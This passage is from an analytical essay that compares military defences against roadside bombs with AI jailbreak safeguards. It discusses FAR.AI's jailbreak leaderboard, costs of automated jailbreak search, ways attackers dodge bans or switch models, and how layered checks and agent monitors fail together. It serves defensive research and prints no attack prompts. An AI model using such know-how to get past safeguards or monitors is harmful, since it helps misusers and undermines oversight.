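The largest expense was the mine-resistant vehicle, or MRAP, which has heavy armour and a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations*, used restricted military data to study the Army's move from light vehicles to medium ones, and later from medium to heavy. They found that replacing light vehicles with medium ones in infantry units cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved. Their preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, which they took as the limit of good value. Medium vehicles did not reduce deaths in administrative and support units.

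A 2012 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, reported that the Army saved one infantry life for every seven medium vehicles it bought, at a total cost of $1 million to $2 million. Switching to the heavier MRAPs, which cost $600,000 apiece, did not appreciably reduce deaths further. Deaths did fall in units with MRAPs, but the researchers attributed this to less intense fighting, according to Breaking Defense (2012). They recommended the heavy vehicles only for the few units in the worst fighting.

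Tadjdeh's *The MRAP* reports a very different figure from the Pentagon office in charge of the vehicles, which credited them with saving 40,000 lives. At about $1.1 million per life, the $45 billion programme would be a bargain. The figure is very hard to believe, because it means that the vehicles prevented about 11 deaths for every American whom bombs killed in both wars. The office may have counted many people who would have survived in a medium vehicle.

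Gayl (2013) raised a more serious challenge in *Incomplete Rohlfs–Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*. He saw no evidence that the study had considered what killed the soldiers, whether they had been in a vehicle, or how survivable each type of vehicle was. The study also ignored when the heavy vehicles began to affect deaths and how units were told to use them. These gaps matter because the death of a soldier shot on foot patrol is not evidence about armour, and many such deaths could hide a benefit to people inside the vehicles.

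Rohlfs and Sullivan, in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, answered that they had controlled for combat activity, troop levels and other vehicles. They also rejected Gayl's preferred measure, deaths per attack, because a vehicle can change when, where and how insurgents attack. Suppose heavy vehicles halve the deaths per attack but have to keep to main roads, where bombers attack them twice as often. The same number of people would die, so total deaths are the better measure when the other side adapts.

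But the study counted only deaths, and INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, objects that it ignored the wounded. INSS puts casualty rates in 2008 at 6% for troops in MRAPs and 22% for those in armoured Humvees. That comparison is crude, since units may have used the two vehicles on different roads and missions. The objection is still good, because bombs wounded more than eight Americans for every one they killed. Rohlfs and Sullivan give good reason to doubt that replacing every medium vehicle saved many lives, but they do not show that it was a waste of money, because a vehicle that mainly prevented serious injuries could have been worth buying.

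### The AI Security Leaderboard

The most detailed cost figures for AI safeguards come from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested the latest models from four companies in July 2026. The team combined 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program picked 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

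They tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each candidate on eight requests from each field. They tried those that worked at least half the time on another 24, and those that passed that round on all 72. They counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a field.

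Three automated judges decided whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. Measured against human judgements of 600 answers, they counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. There were therefore probably more jailbreaks than reported.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per random find | Estimated cost of finding one, by field, except biology |
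|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

In biology, the estimate was over $14,200 for all four models. Gleave thinks this is partly because every company started with biology, and partly because dangerous biological requests are easier to tell from legitimate ones. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes a $58 attack that got harmful information from Grok in every field tested. That is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology.

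Newer models were not always safer. Ten of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on the newer Grok 4.5, but in the other fields the number was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and their successors withstood every candidate.

### What the leaderboard's prices measure

The $58 figure is an average, while the $14,200 figure is a minimum. FAR.AI got the first by dividing what it spent on testing Grok by the 63 jailbreaks it found. It found none in Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had no number to divide by. As with Anthropic's 1,700 hours without a break, a search that finds nothing could still have had about three expected successes, so FAR.AI calculated the minimum as if it had found three. It got the same $14,200 for every model and field where it found nothing, so the figure reflects the size of the search more than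 the strength of any model. Breaking Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol this way might cost anywhere from $15,000 to $15 million.

The last column of the table allows a fairer comparison because FAR.AI calculated every figure in it for the same imaginary attacker, who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first reliable jailbreak. By that measure, the two strongest models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok, depending on the field, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. The prices depend on the attacker's method. An attacker who skipped the cheap first screening would pay $719 to $954 to break Grok, although the models would rank the same.

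All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They cover the fees for using the models but not the labour of building the tools, so they are closer to the cost of finding one more jailbreak than to the cost of starting from nothing. They also leave out adaptive attacks, which can change the success rate considerably. When Cisco compared single requests with longer conversations on 15 models, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 but fell for three Amazon models.

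Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At $100 an hour, two 40-hour weeks would cost $8,000. This is well below FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 because that figure applies only to trying ready-made combinations. The AI Security Institute's experts broke GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, with the help of inside information.

Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, objected that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He is right that the test did not grade severity. FAR.AI chose requests with an obvious harmful purpose, not the most dangerous ones, and did not check whether the answers were accurate. Its outside experts also disagreed about how harmful some of the chemical and explosives requests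 were. But differences in severity don't explain why two competitors withstood the same attacks on the same requests. FAR.AI's comparison of the companies is more reliable than any conclusion about how much harm a Gemini jailbreak would cause.

A common scale for jailbreak severity would help. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported similar jailbreaks to two developers, one said it was an emergency and the other said it was not on the roadmap. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November 2026 modelled on the one for software flaws. A future leaderboard could list separate prices for severe and minor jailbreaks.

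The ranking may already have changed. In August, the security company F5 (2026) also placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own index of resistance to common attacks. A later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, places the newer Grok 4.7 third, which suggests that its developer has fixed some of the weaknesses. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 on average to succeed against Gemini and 71 against GPT. That gap is much smaller than the one FAR.AI found in July, but a single harmful answer is also much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

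### How automation changes the costs

Automation has made it much cheaper to find a first way round a defence. FAR.AI's random search needed no skill once the toolkit existed, and its 63 successes against Grok cost about $3,700 in fees. On Grok, 77% of an expert's choices worked, compared with 6% of the random ones. Skill still matters, but attackers no longer need it to get past a poorly defended model's safeguards.

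AI also lowers the price of attacks that need no jailbreak. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a test by the research group Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attack programs for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. It worked out where to attack from patches that had not yet reached users. A new classifier on a hosted model reveals less, because the developer never sends it to users. Attackers can only infer what has changed from which requests it now blocks.

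Defenders can automate too. The search that finds jailbreaks for $58 each also produces examples for training a classifier, and Timm and colleagues suggest generating millions of them. A developer can run that search before release without facing bans or paying usage fees. OpenAI did something similar with 700,000 hours of processor time, which few attackers could afford. Automation has also cut the time Sangfor needs for a patch from at least 40 hours to as few as 16. Some protection takes more computing. Cisco found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on one Grok model was 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, which made it work through a request before answering.

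Gleave argued for a decade that attackers would keep the advantage, but he now thinks defenders can win where an attacker needs long, detailed help with something plainly harmful. The model has to understand the request and keep cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, which gives the defender many chances to stop the attack. This is plausible for biological weapons on hosted models, where the leaderboard's results support it. It is much less plausible for cyberattacks, because writing malicious software looks much like ordinary programming. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose users can run them without monitors. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one, and *State of Jailbreaks* describes them as about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

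### When a higher price deters

A higher price stops an attacker from breaking a particular defence when

C > min(V, S)

where C is the cost of breaking it, V is what the attacker expects to gain, after allowing for the chance of failure or arrest, and S is the price of another way to get the same result. If C is higher than V and there is no cheaper substitute, the attacker gives up. If C is higher than S but S is lower than V, the attacker goes elsewhere and the harm still happens. The gains in this table are invented, but the prices come from the tests by FAR.AI and Epoch AI.

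| Attacker | Expected gain | Cost of breaking this model | Cheapest substitute | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | $20 | $206 | None | Gives up |
| Criminal gang | $50,000 | $14,200 | None | Pays for the jailbreak |
| Criminal gang | $50,000 | $14,200 | Another hosted model, $206 | Switches models |
| Hacker who wants one attack program | $5,000 | $14,200 | An open-weight model, $1,000 | Switches models |

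In the third row, the developer of the stronger model could make its safeguards ten times as expensive to break without raising the gang's costs. Only better safeguards on the weaker model would raise them, unless the gang needs something that only the stronger model can do. This is why FAR.AI argues that security depends on the weakest capable model within reach. Switching models still takes time and may expose the attacker, so safeguards on one model are useful even when others have none.

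Bombers also had cheap substitutes. Trebbi and colleagues report that the Pentagon spent $2.3 billion on a jammer early in the Afghan war, and that insurgents replaced the jammed triggers with others that cost about the same. Giving up bombs would have been far worse for them, because a bomb explodes after the bomber has left, whereas a gunman has to face American troops. Insurgents therefore had good reason to keep using bombs even when the parts needed to cause one casualty cost $5,300 instead of $1,325. Someone willing to die or kill for a cause may also consider success worth any realistic price.

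A developer can raise C against less determined attackers without a better classifier. Account bans currently add little to it because resellers sell new accounts cheaply. Anthropic blocks accounts from China, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one. He suggests a minimum deposit, which would make new accounts more expensive without identity checks. About one in 16 of FAR.AI's random candidates worked on Grok, and each took 40 requests to screen, so an attacker would need about 640 requests to find one that worked. If the operator banned an account after every ten requests and kept a $20 deposit each time, the bans would add $1,280 to the cost of a jailbreak, which is now $58. An honest customer would pay the $20 once and could spend it on using the model.

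## Which defences lasted longest, and where the comparison with bombs fails

The defences that lasted longest were ones their owners kept changing. Jammers reduced the share of bombs in Iraq that were triggered by radio to a tenth, and classifiers against biological misuse have resisted skilled testers for longer than other AI safeguards. These defences also received a lot of money and expert attention, so updating may not be the only reason they lasted. Few records give both the date a defence entered service and the date it stopped working, so the lifespans in this table are rough.

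| Defence | Observed window of effectiveness | How the defender could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Jammers in Iraq | Weeks at most for one list of frequencies; at least 18 months for jamming as a whole after spring 2006 | Reprogram the jammers |
| Added vehicle armour in Iraq | One to three years | Refit or replace each vehicle |
| Mine rollers | Two years at most | Rebuild or adjust each roller |
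| Metal detectors in Afghanistan | Not known | Issue new equipment |
| Raids on bomb networks | Not known | Choose new targets |
| Refusals of cyber requests | Close to zero when the user had a plausible excuse | Retrain the main model |
| Meta SecAlign, a research defence | About three months | Publish a new version |
| Classifiers against biological misuse | Not known in days; experts needed over seven hours to break one | Retrain and update every user at once |
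| Visible logo on Sora 2 videos | About a week at most | Change new videos only |
| Hidden image watermarks | Not known | Change new images only |

### Which features seem to matter

Of the possible reasons some defences lasted longer than others, updating has the best evidence. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested missed far fewer jailbreaks when it was retrained weekly than when it wasn't retrained. Only the retraining differed, so money and attention can't explain the gap. The attackers in that data were not studying the detector, and a fixed defence would probably do even worse against attackers who were.

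Safeguards in open-weight models have to last without updates. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and did little damage to their other abilities, but that the effect might not survive further training by users.

Narrow safeguards have lasted longer than broad ones in AI, where the institute's experts needed hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse and minutes for most other harmful content. Jammers were also narrow, since they worked only on radio signals, but bombers got around them by going back to wires. Insurgents could switch because they wanted to hit a vehicle and did not care which trigger they used, whereas someone who wants help with a pathogen gains nothing from jailbreaking a model for malware. A narrow defence can therefore last if it covers every route to what the attacker wants.

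Some defences kept hampering attackers who already knew how to beat them. RAND's example is forensic science in Northern Ireland. IRA members learned to avoid leaving evidence, but they had to take the same precautions on every operation, and a single lapse could still put them in prison. Brendan Hughes, a senior member, said that technology had brought the group "to a standstill where it could move very, very little". RAND calls this burden a drag. The burden was heavier in England, where the IRA worked in small cells, than in Northern Ireland, where it had more people to share the work.

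A baseball cap, by contrast, took almost no effort to wear and defeated both street cameras and any face recognition added to them. Most jailbreaks are like the cap, because reusing a piece of text takes almost no effort. Classifiers and refusals therefore do little to slow someone who already has a working jailbreak. Identity checks, stored records and reports to the police could do more, since a misuser has to stay hidden every time. The evidence for this in AI is weak, because published figures on bans don't show how many people gave up.

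### What an extra layer is worth

Nearly every developer recommends layers of defence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If the same attacks get past every layer, the share is still 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same comparison for ten methods of making AI systems safe. If each method has a 10% chance of failing, all ten fail together one time in ten billion when their failures are independent, and one time in ten when their failures are perfectly correlated.

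Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. For two layers that each miss a share p of attacks, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p at 10%, both layers miss 1% of attacks when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1.

A few attacks that get past every layer can also cancel most of the benefit of adding layers. Suppose that each layer misses 10% of attacks in total, including the same 2% that every layer misses, and that the layers miss the others independently. Three layers together would then miss just over 2%, and 30 layers would still miss 2%. A universal jailbreak that works on every layer has this effect.

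Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on AI agents miss the same actions. AI agents are models that carry out tasks such as running commands on a computer. The test used 560 actions that a good check should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected from independent judges. A list of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% got past both the list and one of the judges, about the rate expected from independent checks.

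Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the share that all the layers miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to about two layers.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, which cut the number of actions they missed by a fifth, but a group of three judges would have stopped all the newly caught actions anyway. Dung and Mai argue on theoretical grounds that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails in different circumstances from the others, and Yang's results support this.

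These figures come from a test in which nobody was trying to beat the checks. Yang warns that an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection of actions from areas they were not designed for.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on a small open-weight model against adaptive attacks. Without any safeguard, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time. Tested alone, five of the seven made no measurable difference, and a sixth lowered the rate to 65%. The seventh, a separate classifier, cut it to 3%, but let through 19% of another kind of attack.

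One of the failed safeguards was a probe that distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones very well but blocked none of the prompts designed to get past it. Testing it only on ordinary prompts would have made it look like a valuable extra layer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that the complete stack let through more attacks than separate tests of each safeguard predicted. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but this overlap was no greater than the overlap between the requests on which two runs of the same attack succeeded against the unguarded model. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful answers were easier to get out of the model than others. If that is true of larger models, using more varied safeguards would remove only part of the overlap. The experiment used an old model that was easy to jailbreak, so its percentages shouldn't be applied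 to the classifiers of large AI companies.

Layers also add false alarms. If three independent layers each block 1% of harmless requests, together they block almost 3%. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts, more than the 60% predicted from separate tests. Many of these prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but no company could sell a service with a refusal rate close to this.

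Layers are still worth having. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady work on layered defences. Anthropic's probes and classifiers also caught different things and worked better together. But a developer should measure the miss rate of the whole stack under attack, because multiplying the layers' separate miss rates can make the stack look several times safer than it is.

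### Secret or public defences

Secrecy helps a defender. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that a well-built system may be harder to attack if its owner also hides how it works. They object to relying on secrecy, because it can give the owner a false sense of security and keeps outsiders from finding flaws. Publishing an attack can also help other designers avoid the mistake it exploited.

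In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire starts from two slogans that seem to contradict each other, the computer experts' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". One variable in his model is how much an attacker learns from each attack (Shostack + Friends, *Swire on Disclosure*, 2004). In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire gives the example of a military base, which nobody expects to publish the location of its booby traps. An intruder who sets one off is unlikely to get a second try.

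In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a post to a mailing list for security researchers, Aitel (2004) argued with Swire about whether this reasoning applied to software. Aitel said that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire answered that this isn't always possible when the program runs on someone else's system. Aitel's argument fits open-weight models, which users can attack as often as they like, while Swire's fits hosted models, at least when the provider bans people who keep trying.

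Secrecy seems to help AI defences only a little, judging by the best available figure. Hiding the design of the MELON defence stopped about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is one result for one research defence, but it fits the general experience that hiding a weak design doesn't make it secure. A sensible developer would publish the design and test results but share details such as exact blocking thresholds only with the red team.

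Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from past defences. Trebbi and colleagues could not determine when any device in Afghanistan failed because the military would not declassify the records they needed.

### RAND's design advice

RAND's case studies led it to recommend testing a defence with a red team before deploying it, asking what an attacker would need to learn to defeat it, making it flexible, and considering what attackers will turn to instead. This advice is based on only four conflicts, so AI offers a useful separate check on it.

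The AI evidence strongly supports red-teaming. Defences that looked nearly perfect on fixed tests failed once Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks, and outside testers found new jailbreaks in every round of work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also used outside teams for its classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues thank the AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system. RAND would also test equipment that attackers never see directly, such as databases. For an AI company, that would include the systems that review conversations afterwards. The evidence doesn't show how much longer a safeguard lasts in use because a red team attacked it first.

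RAND suggests asking whether a defence depends on a secret, and whether attackers could discover that secret by probing. Secrecy seems to matter for AI as well, since inside information probably helped the AI Security Institute break GPT-5.6 Sol when FAR.AI could not. But the two teams also had different methods and budgets.

RAND contrasts a fixed fortress with a set of measures that defenders can adjust and move as attackers find weak points. For example, it suggests that a site could put up extra barriers when guards notice the early stages of an attack. OpenAI similarly has a model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. The retraining experiments also support RAND's advice to keep adjusting defences.

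RAND, like Dung and Mai, adds that defenders should keep alternatives in reserve. For example, an older model answers the requests that Fable's classifier blocks.

The last piece of advice has the least evidence from AI behind it. RAND warns that pressure from security forces can remove a group's less capable members and leave a hardened core, and that Israeli security measures gave Hamas a reason to seek expertise from Hizballah. Strict safeguards on hosted models could similarly push misusers towards open-weight models, where no provider can see what they are doing. At least one hacker in the Talos logs did switch, but a single case can't establish how common this is. A provider that pushes away its most determined misusers should not count all of their requests as harm prevented, though this doesn't mean that hosted models should refuse less.

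### Where the comparison fails

An AI developer makes both the dangerous capability and the safeguard, whereas armies did not make the bombs they were defending against. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer can delay the model or offer it to fewer people. It can also withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable. Armies had no comparable options, and developers give up much of their control when they release a model's weights.

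AI providers are also less likely than soldiers to notice when a defence fails. Patrols often didn't know when a jammer had saved them, but they knew when a bomb went off. A provider can count the requests its classifier blocks, but may never notice a jailbreak that works. Aitel made much the same point about hacking when he asked Swire, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Estimates of how long AI safeguards last are therefore probably too long when they depend on the provider noticing the first failure.

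In other ways the provider is much better off, because it can update every user at once, while the Army took weeks to reprogram its jammers. But attackers have an easier time than bombers did, because they lose little or nothing when an attempt fails. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that also worked on leading systems. Attackers can therefore develop some of their attacks where no provider can watch them.

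The records also cover different kinds of people. The Afghan data cover tens of thousands of attempts by people who wanted to kill, whereas most public jailbreaks come from researchers, who have time, skill and often the developer's help, and who generally report what they find. Their results show what a capable attacker could do but give little idea of how many hostile people try, how hard they try or how often they succeed. The Talos logs provide only some of this information, because the most careful criminals may be missing from them.

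Rates are also less useful when one success could cause a disaster. A defence that stopped 99% of roadside bombs would have been a triumph. Suppose, though, that 20 people a year make a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon, and that each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A person who gets help from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to cause an epidemic. But the average success rate, which was the right measure for patrols, would be a poor measure of this risk.

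Finally, bombings in Iraq fell in large part because of politics. AI companies can't expect that kind of relief, because misusers are scattered and mostly anonymous, and nobody can negotiate on their behalf.

### Bombs or computer security as the guide

Ordinary computer security is a closer match for much of this. As with AI, attackers work from a distance, copy successful methods for free and face defenders who can update software quickly. Security researchers have spent decades working out how to report flaws, when to publish them and how to test systems. Hall and colleagues emphasise that a good threat model includes what a system does not protect against. Including this would help AI companies whose classifiers cover biological weapons but not most other harms.

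FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards draws on this tradition. It lists known attacks that any leading model should withstand, and it is based only on defences that at least some developers already use. A model that fails therefore has a weakness its developer could have fixed, though a model that passes may still be easy to break in some new way.

The comparison with computer security can mislead, however, because patching a jailbreak is seldom as final as fixing a bug in a program. Harmful requests also often lack the fairly clear definition that software faults tend to have. The contest over bombs is the better guide here, because each new defence reduced the danger without ending it, and the bombers switched to whatever methods still worked.

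Aitel flatly rejected the claim that there is no necessary difference between computer and physical security. He was right that they differ greatly in practice, but many of the differences are matters of degree, such as how many tries an attacker gets, how much the attacker learns from each one and what the attacker loses by failing. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model is at one extreme, with unlimited tries and no penalty for failure, and one who plants a bomb on a guarded road is near the other. An attacker using a hosted model can be closer to either, depending on how well the provider detects and bans people who misuse it. Lessons from bombs should therefore apply best to hosted models with strict account checks, and hardly at all to open-weight models.

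The bomb records also include a count of failed attempts, which lists of software flaws and jailbreaks lack. To judge a safeguard in the same way, researchers would need each company's monthly figures for blocked attempts, jailbreaks discovered later and the days taken to fix them.
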